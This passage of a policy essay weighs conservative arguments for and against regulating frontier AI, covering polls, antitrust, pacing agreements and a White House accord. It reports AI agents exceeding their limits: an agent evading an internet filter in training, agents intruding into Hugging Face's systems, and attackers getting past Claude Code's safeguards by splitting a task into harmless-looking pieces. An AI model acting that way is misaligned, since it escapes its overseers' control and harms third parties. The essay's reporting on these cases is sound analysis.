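*Trump, Anthropic, and What We Should Fear from AI*, in Chronicles, another conservative magazine, raises the more basic question of whether private companies should be allowed to build such systems at all. It complains that neither Ball nor the journalist Ezra Klein defended this in their conversation. Ball's article on Mythos offers a defense of sorts, arguing that a government project would have less talent, capital and dynamism. That may persuade readers who already think somebody should build the technology, but many social conservatives are not sure that anybody should.

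## The case that the AI market needs rules

Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, wants AI to be built and expects it to catch cancers earlier, lower grocery bills and take over work such as bomb disposal. But he disagrees with other conservatives who say that customers, investors, insurers, rivals and lawsuits will make unsafe AI companies safer without new rules. In *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* (Washington Examiner, 14 May 2026), he argues that markets depend on rules such as antitrust law, consumer protection and basic child-safety requirements, and that AI should be no exception. A few companies control the best models, the largest datasets and the computing power that a challenger would need. He thinks government waited too long to act on social media, which left a few companies entrenched and the harm almost impossible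 to undo.

Thayer asks for "clear rules around transparency, accountability, and fair access" and says they need not be heavy-handed. He does not define the three terms there, but he proposed a long list of policies in August in *Human Flourishing in the Age of AI* (Thayer, 2026). He would make chatbot companies verify ages and let parents see and cut off a child's conversations. He wants antitrust action against companies that coordinate prices through algorithms, limits on AI from hostile countries, and a duty to enforce terms of service evenly regardless of a user's politics. He would also go well beyond transparency by imposing tariffs on chip firms that make fewer chips in America than their customers import.

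Other conservatives who distrust the AI market share some of these aims for different reasons. Some of their objections are to what Friedman and Hayek would recognize as market failures, but others are moral and would remain even if the market worked perfectly.

### Concentrated power

Friedman held that an exchange is truly voluntary only when nearly equivalent alternatives exist. He counted technical monopoly, where one producer can serve a market most cheaply, among the few problems that might justify government action. Even then, he thought a private monopoly was often the least bad option. A free-market economist should therefore take seriously Thayer's complaint about who controls the inputs.

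The facts only partly support the case for rules. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, but buyers can choose among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

Thayer's best example of market power is RealPage, whose software allegedly let competing landlords pool private data and push rents up together. The Justice Department and eight states sued the company in August 2024. Price-fixing is a market failure, but the government dealt with it under existing antitrust law, and a consent decree now bars RealPage from using competitors' private data and requires a monitor. A free-market conservative can cite the case as proof that no new statute was necessary.

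Electricity is a better example of an externality. If a utility upgrades its grid for a data center and spreads the cost over every household, people who never dealt with the AI company pay part of the cost of serving it. Seven technology companies have pledged to cover such costs, and Thayer would make the pledge binding. He weakens his case by writing that data centers raised Americans' utility bills by 63 percent. That figure comes from the monitor of the PJM power market, which serves all or part of 13 states. The monitor attributed about 63 percent of the cost of one auction for generating capacity, or $9.3 billion, to data centers.

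He also worries about political influence. He cites a study of 24 language models that found almost all the popular ones left of center, and compares a model that millions of people consult every day to a public utility. He accepts that private companies may build biased models, but wants disclosure, and legal consequences for companies that falsely claim to have no bias. Hayek counted preventing fraud and deception among the state's proper tasks, so a rule against false claims of neutrality is easy to defend. A duty to treat every viewpoint equally is much harder to defend, because officials would have to decide what counts as equal treatment and would be regulating speech.

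### Children and families

Senator Josh Hawley's liability bills follow from his view that an AI system is a product whose maker must answer for the damage it does. Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Politico, describes his "populist push" as part of a longer record in which he has gone after social media companies over alleged censorship of conservatives, fought the Flock network of traffic cameras, and warned that chatbots endanger children. He distrusts large technology companies in all these cases, whether or not the market is competitive.

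*Beyond Safetyism*, published in the conservative policy journal *American Affairs* on 20 August 2025, makes the most carefully limited proposal from this wing. It argues that conservatives associate AI safety with pandemic restrictions and progressive rules on bias, and that the public will not act on remote threats. It recommends beginning with harms that are already visible: students have chatbots write their essays, users believe invented facts, lonely people grow attached to software, and nobody can say who is responsible when a chatbot encourages a suicide.

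The proposal relies on a distinction between what a model can do and how it presents itself. A very capable system could answer through a plain text screen or in a robotic voice. Companies give it a warm, flattering personality because engagement makes money, and most of the harms come from that personality. Government could therefore keep children away from chatbots without slowing research on cancer or robotics. Minors would need the consent and supervision of a parent or teacher, and companies could earn easier access for a product by showing that it suited children. A tutor bot that chatted with a student would need an age check, but a program that picked math problems for the student would not.

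Supporters of AI rules can point to how companies have handled young users. OpenAI's terms required parental consent for users aged 13 to 18, but its sign-up process took about twenty seconds and checked neither age nor consent. Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to children's accounts without telling the parents who managed them.

Friedman would have classed this as paternalism, not as a neighborhood effect. He accepted that freedom makes sense only for responsible individuals, which excludes children, but he disliked the category because it lets officials judge who is responsible. An age limit avoids much of that problem by leaving the decision to parents. Part of the problem is also a lack of information, because parents cannot judge a conversation they never see. Thayer's example is Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after ChatGPT discouraged him from letting his family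 notice his distress.

The legal basis is weaker than American Affairs suggests. It relies on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the 2025 Supreme Court ruling that upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. The justices based that ruling on a state's power to keep children from sexual material. Most of what a chatbot writes is not sexual, so a law covering all chatbots could face a stricter test.

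The essay acknowledges that its plan leaves out many problems, including rogue models, biological weapons, large cyberattacks and lost jobs. Its political forecast has held up poorly. About 8 in 10 American adults now say it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, an Associated Press report on a poll by AP and the research center NORC. Republicans and Democrats largely agree on this.

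### Human dignity

Some social conservatives object to AI products that cause no harm in the economist's sense. Their most considered statement comes from AEI, a think tank better known for defending free markets. M. Anthony Mills, who directs AEI's technology program, had called for a successor to President George W. Bush's bioethics council. When the White House did not create one, AEI set up its own, which Mills launched on 23 February 2026. Catholic World Report's *Council on AI ethics formed to balance innovation with human dignity* quotes him describing its members as "secular, religious, liberal, conservative, or other".

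The theologian Brian Boyd wrote its founding document with two other members. In *Offloading Ourselves*, he sets aside the question of what to do about AI until people have a better idea of who they are and hope to become. He begins with feelings of unease, such as the disappointment many churchgoers would feel if their pastor admitted that a chatbot wrote his sermon, even if the sermon was good. Leon Kass, who chaired the Bush council, called such reactions "the wisdom of repugnance" when he argued against human cloning. Like Kass, Boyd treats them as reasons to stop and think, though he admits that they "may provoke more than they prove".

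One of his cases shows why no market result would settle the matter. Celeste, a 66-year-old woman who has divorced twice, has a ChatGPT boyfriend called Max, who never argues and whom she can switch off. "Why should love be so hard and painful?" she asks her son, who thinks that working through disagreements is part of love. She is an informed adult, the product does what she wants, and she is happy with it. Friedman would see no market failure here, and more competition would presumably give her a better companion. If the arrangement is wrong, the reasons have nothing to do with prices, information or harm to third parties.

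Boyd blames the market for part of the problem. He writes that "there are no AI companions, only AI companies", and that the profit motive rewards these companies for exploiting loneliness. Yet the document proposes no rules. Mills had argued in The New Atlantis' *A President's Council on Artificial Intelligence* that federal regulation is not always the best response to technological change. The American Enterprise Institute's web page *AI Ethics Council* states that the council's 19 members do not speak for AEI.

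Compact finds the reasons for this restraint plausible but also sees the restraint as a sign of strain between religious conservatives and enthusiasts for rapid AI development. It notes that Kass influenced an attempt to ban human cloning and that the council's arguments could support a ban on superintelligence. A free-market conservative has reason to be wary of such a ban. Unease about Max is a good reason for Celeste's son to talk to her, but it does not show that Congress should ban Max for everyone.

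Thayer is less cautious about law. He wants guardrails to keep AI from replacing people's relationships with God, spouses, children, doctors and neighbors. He also writes that the state should not dictate the substance of a good life, but he does not explain how a rule protecting someone's relationship with God would avoid doing so.

Steve Bannon goes further than either of them. His program *War Room* has long had an editor for transhumanism, the hope of overcoming human limits by merging with machines, which Bannon regards as a threat to humanity. In 2025 he campaigned against the proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. That October he signed a public statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. His position does not depend on any market failure, because better-informed customers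 and stronger competition would not reassure someone who thinks the product should not exist. On this point Bannon is closer to Bernie Sanders than to Thayer.

### National security

Thayer's argument from national defense is the easiest for free-market conservatives to accept, since Friedman counted defense as a job for government. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to spy on about 30 organizations. The attackers got past the model's safeguards by dividing the work into small tasks that looked harmless, and the AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation. Anthropic's paying customers were not the main victims, so customer demand gave the company little reason to prevent the attack. Thayer concludes that government must ensure that new models' safeguards resist such tricks and must prepare to respond to AI-enabled attacks.

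Dean Ball would accept most of that, but Thayer trusts the security agencies much more than Ball does. Thayer cites the Department of War's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk as a sign that the administration no longer takes companies at their word. The same dispute made Ball more wary of officials.

National security is also a broad category, in which Thayer includes labels showing an AI application's country of origin, forced divestment by investors from hostile countries, and tariffs on countries that hack American infrastructure. Some of these might be justified, but each would need its own evidence. He also overstates what the companies have admitted, claiming that Anthropic's Dario Amodei sees a 25 percent chance that AI destroys humanity. Amodei gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", which includes many outcomes short of extinction.

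### The comparison with social media

Thayer and American Affairs both compare chatbots to social media, and the comparison is strongest on business incentives. Social media companies learned to profit from holding people's attention, and companies that make companion chatbots can profit from users' affection. American Affairs draws on the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge, who blame smartphones and social media for much of the harm to a generation of teenagers. Their explanation remains disputed. A National Academies committee concluded in 2023 that the research did not show social media changing adolescent health across the whole population, though it found harm to some young people. The comparison is therefore a good reason to watch chatbots closely, but it does not prove that regulating social media early would have prevented a known amount of harm.

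The comparison with social media works less well on market power. In November 2025 a federal judge rejected the Federal Trade Commission's claim that Meta held an illegal monopoly, largely because TikTok had become a serious competitor. Social networks also hold on to users because leaving means losing contact with friends, which is mostly not a concern with chatbots. Switching from ChatGPT to Claude is fairly easy, at least until a chatbot has accumulated years of personal history.

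Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects social media platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. A libertarian can therefore blame part of the damage from social media on a special privilege and conclude that Congress should not give AI companies the same one. This argument supports Hawley's approach better than Thayer's longer list. In 2023 Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to deny Section 230 protection to generative AI. Courts may not need the bill to deny that protection, because a chatbot's words come from the company's own model.

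Comparing AI to social media may even encourage too much patience about catastrophic risk. Social media's effects built up over more than a decade, so researchers had time to argue about them. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for days before anyone at OpenAI realized it.

### Are these liberal policies under another name?

On 11 May, David Burton, an economic policy researcher at the Advancing American Freedom Foundation, made a blunt free-market case against "common good conservatism" and similar movements. His Washington Examiner essay, *Liberal policies don’t work even when rebranded as ‘conservative’* (2026), argues that they revive the high-regulation, high-tariff program of late twentieth-century Democrats and that their language is close to the Democratic platforms of 1976 to 1988. He does not mention AI, but he includes "advancing human flourishing" in his list of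 slogans. The next day, the Washington Examiner published Thayer's companion essay, *AI must serve human flourishing* (2026).

Burton's charge fits some of Thayer's program. The chip quota and the preference for policies that augment workers without replacing them are industrial policy, and Thayer wrote a Supreme Court brief with Zephyr Teachout, a progressive law professor. The charge does not fit the rest of the program, because conservatives supported age limits on pornography long before AI, and Burton himself lists traditional values and a strong national defense among the things worth conserving.

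As evidence, he points out that Mississippi, the state with the lowest median household income, is still about 20 percent richer than Britain, and that conservative parties abroad collapsed after adopting big-government policies. Canada's Progressive Conservatives, who fell to two seats in 1993, fit this argument poorly because they had signed a free-trade agreement with the United States a few years earlier. None of this shows whether an age check on chatbots would work. A policy's origin is a reason for suspicion, but a conservative still has to ask what the policy costs and whether it does any good.

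### Republican voters

Republican voters say they want more regulation of AI, although Burton warns that voters punish big-government conservatives. Fox News asked about it twice in 2026, in *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* and *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*. The Program for Public Consultation's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested proposals drawn from bills in Congress, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers* (2026) reports on voters in Georgia, a competitive state.

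| Poll | Sample and date | Question | Republican answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 1,005 registered voters, 23–26 January | Confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly | Confident: 57% of MAGA supporters, 55% of Republican men |
| Fox News | 1,002 registered voters, 15–18 May | Which should take priority, protecting public interests or promoting innovation | 77% public interests |
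| Program for Public Consultation | National survey, published 20 July | A new federal agency to monitor AI, define best practices and enforce regulation | 79% in favor |
| The Atlanta Journal-Constitution | 1,000 likely Georgia voters, 7–15 October | Whether government should do more to regulate AI, rather than companies regulating themselves | 61% want government to do more |

The Fox and Georgia polls each have a margin of error of about three points for the full sample and a larger one for Republicans alone. Other surveys show opinion leaning the same way. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that most Republicans think government has done "too little" to regulate AI.

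Poll results depend a good deal on wording. Few people will rank innovation above "public interests" when a pollster offers only those two choices. The July survey's question makes the new agency sound helpful and does not mention cost or delay. Some respondents, however, have heard the arguments against regulation. In an earlier survey, the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that majorities in both parties accepted that regulation could harm innovation and still supported five proposals from Congress.

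Supporting AI rules in general also does not mean supporting rules on frontier models. The 78 percent of Republicans who backed government testing in the July survey were asked about programs that decide insurance claims, loans and hiring. In the AP-NORC poll, only about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about three-quarters of Democrats, and Republicans cared more about competing with China.

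A Republican majority built on the January results could be fragile. Among all voters, 63 percent lacked confidence in Washington's ability to regulate AI. MAGA supporters were among the few groups in which most people were confident, probably because Trump was running the government. They might feel differently about the same agency under a Democratic president.

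## Whether AI companies correct themselves

Republican voters may want rules, but rules are worthwhile only if the companies would behave worse without them. Many free-market writers doubt that they would, because they expect the market to punish an unsafe company. Before 2026 there was little evidence for or against this claim. Then the leading companies had accidents that became public, and no federal AI law specified how they had to respond.

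The claim holds only if a company gives something up for safety because of market pressure. The companies did give things up in 2026, but their reasons are harder to establish.

### Pauses and a withheld release

Sam Altman said in July that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for the models it was preparing to release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The company's *Path to Astra* says its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Six days later, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship.

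The September pause went further. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter that restricted its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then suspended other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press linked the pause to a different discovery, that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

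On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

Anthropic disclosed on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. Meta delayed a model called Muse over safety and security concerns. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited the delay when he suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown.

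A company that holds back a finished model gives up sales while its rivals keep selling. But most of the pauses lasted weeks, and the first round at OpenAI did not fix the problem. An agent got around its controls again less than a month after the big training run resumed.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's best-known safety promise was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

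Anthropic's weaker pledge counts against market self-correction more directly than any accident does. Anthropic markets itself as cautious, so if customers and investors rewarded caution enough to cover its cost, it should have been the last company to weaken its pledge. It explicitly cited competitors when it did so. The case is less simple because Anthropic paused some of its training six months later, although its new policy did not require a pause while it was behind competitors. Still, customers or regulators can hold a company to a published rule more easily than they can predict its good judgment.

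### Customers and investors

If customers discipline AI companies, a company whose agents break into someone else's computers should lose business. OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was more than $40 billion, according to a mid-August report. Axios reported that it was close to $70 billion by the end of September, but its sources were unnamed, so the figure deserves some caution. A source told Reuters that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

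A defender of the market can fairly reply that the breach did not hurt OpenAI's customers, whose product worked as before. The main alternative, Anthropic, did not look much safer, since it had just disclosed similar intrusions by its own models. OpenAI's sales might also have grown faster without the breach. But this is a large concession, because it means that harm to people who are not customers goes unpunished.

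Customers can even push a company toward fewer safeguards by switching to less cautious products. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Hugging Face could not use Anthropic's best models to work out what the agents had done to it, because those models refuse many questions about hacking. It used GLM instead, a Chinese open-weight model with fewer restrictions.

Investors should react faster than customers, since a share price reflects expected future losses as well as present sales. Bloomberg reported in late September that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, compared with $852 billion in March. Anthropic's value nearly doubled between May and its stock market listing in the autumn. Neither increase shows that investors ignored safety, since they may have judged the risk small or thought that both companies were handling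 it. But shareholders are also judgment-proof, in that they can lose no more than they have invested.

OpenAI postponed its stock market listing until 2027. The company cited concerns about AI safety and the need for more cooperation between industry and government, but The American Conservative suspects that its growing losses were the bigger reason. If the company's explanation is true, it gave up easy access to capital for safety, though investors had not demanded that.

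Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that while Anthropic's chief executive was calling for a slowdown, the company was preparing its listing and telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. A company that has sold its shares on the prospect of such growth will find a long pause harder to explain.

### Insurers, rivals and reputation

Insurance seems to have had no part in the pauses of 2026. An insurer that understood AI would charge a careless developer more than a careful one, but several insurers moved to exclude AI claims before the breach. Even the highest figure reported for OpenAI's cover, $300 million, is about 0.02 percent of the valuation the company was seeking, so the premium could hardly affect how it trains a model.

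Competition between AI companies can improve or weaken safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a free-market case that it can improve safety. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when candidates join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because no one directs it. He calls it a "Race to the Top" and thinks it also works to some extent through customers and the media.

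The same essay concedes that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting mechanism but suspects that it can lead other companies to overestimate how much recruits care about safety practices. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic know they have to fit its culture, so they will praise its safety practices whether or not they care about them.

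One episode fits Amodei's account well. On 12 September he committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. No law required either promise. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* calls Altman's pledge a direct mirror of Amodei's first proposal. Anthropic's February policy counts against Amodei's account, because it made a rival's progress a reason not to pause.

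Reputation probably did more than any other channel. OpenAI needed the trust of its employees as well as the public, and many employees were alarmed. Fortune reported that more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July. The signers, who included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to back an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison, who quoted this wording, counted 1,324 signatures. thezvi wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

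Engineers with scarce skills can leave a company they distrust, a form of market pressure Friedman would have recognized. But these engineers used their influence to ask for government help, which suggests that they did not expect their companies or the market to solve the problem alone. Reputation also restrains a company only if people learn what happened, and the public learned of the intrusions by Anthropic's models only because the company announced them.

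### Why the companies held back

Fear of a new federal law is a weak explanation for the pauses. OpenAI's first pause came in July, well before the September calls for oversight. Even after those calls, legislation looked unlikely. Donald Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy", and the House was about to leave Washington until after the election, The Korea Times reported. Trump later promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry in any way, in a post quoted by Townhall.

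Fear of government in general is a better explanation, because the June order against Fable 5 had shown that this administration could act without a new law. Axios later reported that the Federal Trade Commission had been investigating AI companies since before OpenAI disclosed the breach, though it is unclear when the companies learned of the investigation. The companies also faced the threat of lawsuits, which supports the market side of the argument.

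Conscience is the hardest motive to test, because anyone can claim it. Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He was chief scientist of a company that was about to pause again, so the statement at least went against his own interest. Altman told Axios that he felt the breach "viscerally", unlike earlier security failures. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to do what it thought right.

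The products a company holds back are better evidence of whether it corrects itself than its executives' statements. GPT-6.1 Astra, which was held back, had a defect that buyers would have noticed, because they would not want to give an agent access to company files if it might exceed its instructions. John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, makes the general point in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, calling a rogue model "an actual business risk". Ordinary commercial judgment can explain the decision to hold the model back, even without regulation or moral concern.

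Pauses in training are different because customers never see the models involved. OpenAI acted in September on an incident inside its own training system, so customer pressure seems an unlikely cause. Publicity, legal risk, worried staff and the company's own alarm are all plausible causes, but the public record does not show how much each contributed. A free-market conservative can reasonably credit the market with the withheld release, but has a much weaker case for crediting it with the training pauses.

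### Why one company may not slow down alone

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He had changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its next generation, and because the Hugging Face breach had shown what a swarm of agents would do in pursuit of a goal nobody had set. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

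He proposes that companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, with outside evaluators confirming it. He thinks a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, when the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling strong ones. He argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei's plan has three steps: evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and the rate of progress, and then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic committed immediately to the first step, but not to slowing down alone for a year or two. Amodei writes that a coordinated strategy would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which implies that an uncoordinated one would sacrifice it.

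Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated. Suppose two AI companies each expect to earn $200 billion over the next few years. A company that races while the other slows down takes $50 billion of business from it. Each company that races also creates a danger that costs it and its rival an expected $30 billion each, through lawsuits and lost public trust in AI. The table shows what one company can expect to earn.

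| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | $200 billion | $120 billion |
| Company races | $220 billion | $140 billion |

Racing earns a company $20 billion more whether or not the other one races, so both race and end up with $140 billion each instead of $200 billion. A racing company gains $50 billion in business, at an expected cost to itself of $30 billion. For the market to correct itself, customers, insurers and courts would have to raise that cost above $50 billion, and then each company would slow down without waiting for the other. The growth in revenue after July suggests that the penalty for an accident like the Hugging Face breach is small.

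The invented figures make the trap look harder to escape than it has been. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work on their own in 2026, and neither lost its place at the frontier. A company can evidently slow down for a few weeks without falling behind. Nobody knows whether it could do so for the year or two that Amodei wants, and Anthropic's February policy suggests that its leaders doubted it.

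OpenAI anticipated the problem in its charter, which Lawfare quotes as expressing concern about late-stage development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

### The antitrust obstacle

Two companies in this position would normally make a deal, but Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, courts condemn some kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing and bare agreements to limit output, without asking about their effects. They judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

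An agreement among AI companies to develop more slowly could look like a limit on output, and a good motive might not excuse it. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. Holland & Knight thinks much depends on the form of a deal. Companies that invest jointly in safety research but set their own timetables are in a far better position than companies that agree to slow down together. A federal law on joint research gives only part of the protection a pacing agreement would need.

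A company that pauses by itself runs little antitrust risk, because a case under Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. An article in Lawfare applies this rule to a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. If a model failed a test for dangerous abilities, its developer would stop work on it and notify the other companies, which would pause work on similar models until someone had investigated the danger and reduced it. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to join the pause, but it rises as the commitment becomes firmer. Companies are therefore safest legally when they can drop the promise at will, but that kind of promise is also the most likely to fail when a rival pulls ahead.

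Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust law can also discourage milder cooperation between companies, such as testing models together or sharing information about dangers, even when the benefit is clear. Amodei wants an exemption, which Miller (2026) describes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* as a waiver that would let competing companies discuss joint limits on the pace of development.

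### The free-market reply

The American Conservative argues that an agreement among competitors to do less is a cartel, whatever its members call it. Training frontier models is very expensive, and companies spend the money partly because they fear being overtaken. If they all slowed down, each could spend less without losing its place. The magazine cites Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, who proposed during the Depression that government help industries organize to keep prices up. His plan influenced the National Recovery Administration, the New Deal agency that let industries write their own codes.

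The magazine also compares AI companies with the railroads. Cartels fail when members cheat, and railroads used to cheat by secretly giving customers rebates. Once the law made them publish their rates, each railroad could see whether the others were keeping to the agreed price. The magazine thinks that opening every AI company's books to evaluators would enforce an AI cartel in the same way.

The objection is good because the prisoner's dilemma also describes ordinary competition. Two shops that cut prices to win each other's customers both end up poorer, and antitrust law is meant to keep them in that position because shoppers benefit. AI users likewise get better models sooner when companies race, and an agreement to slow down would take that gain from them.

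A price war hurts mainly the shops, while a race in AI may also hurt people who neither own nor use the product. A free-market conservative who thinks the danger to those people is small should oppose any antitrust waiver. One who thinks it is large can accept limits on the race, but should still ask who sets them. A law from Congress would need no waiver, and Amodei himself calls regulation of all American frontier companies the "most effective method of pacing". Voters can read a statute and later get it repealed, which they cannot do with a private agreement. Stigler would answer that the most durable cartels have been those that government enforced.

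David Sacks has suggested that the two leading companies simply slow down. This avoids the legal problem of an agreement between competitors only if each company decides alone. The prisoner's dilemma makes slowing down least attractive in that case, because the other company could keep going and gain an advantage.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Amodei for Anthropic and Elon Musk for xAI. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* names co-founder Greg Brockman as OpenAI's signatory, while AP names Altman.

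The signers agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and makes sure that its models do not hack other systems.
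2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards. The text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

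*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and that a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. The auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's own directors. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, told a Senate hearing the next day that Congress had to make sure such commitments were not "just empty declarations", according to Roll Call.

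A conservative who distrusts regulators can still find much to like in the accord. Directors already owe duties to shareholders, and audit committees are familiar from corporate finance. The terms address the July breach because they cover models in training and forbid unintended hacking. But the accord is poor evidence for market self-correction, since the companies signed it with a president whose officials had shut off an American model three months earlier. It also does not resolve the antitrust problem, because Trump's signature does not amend the Sherman Act. Competitors who meet to set standards still have to avoid agreeing on how fast to work.

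### Outside evaluators since the accord

Anthropic's compliance is the best documented of any signatory's, although it began this work before the accord existed. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity for such work, whereas The American Conservative writes that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion.

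On 15 October Anthropic began giving six staff from METR, which had also investigated the Hugging Face breach, access close to an employee's. They received company laptops, office space and internal tools like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish their findings without approval, and Anthropic can ask them to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model design. METR may say publicly that a passage was removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

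Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in a middle tier see more than SecureBio does and can publish without permission. METR was the only evaluator in the top tier in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

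Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it for money or operations. METR seems to meet that standard more easily than Accenture, a large commercial firm that is investing alongside the company it will evaluate. Anthropic concedes that nobody has yet settled how to pay for independent evaluation.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic likens the arrangement to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but Krell notes that bank examiners work in whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of practice behind them. He would judge the company by whether it adds evaluators as its models improve. His criticism seems fair, though six people with access to internal records will learn far more than the outsiders who had six days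 at OpenAI in August.

OpenAI has promised similar access. By the time of Amodei's second essay, thezvi had concluded that the companies were letting evaluators in but not giving them the full employee-like access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Amodei wrote in that essay that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", and he asked Congress to require embedded evaluators by law. Until it does, each company will decide what METR and similar evaluators can see.

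## Hearings and congressional investigations

Congress does not need a new law to ask AI companies many of the questions that METR's staff are now asking. It can write to a company, invite its executives to a hearing or, if they refuse, subpoena them. A hearing is the least intrusive thing government can do about frontier AI, because the company only has to provide information. The company can keep training and selling its models, and any pressure comes from how customers, reporters, insurers and voters respond to the answers.

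### The power to investigate

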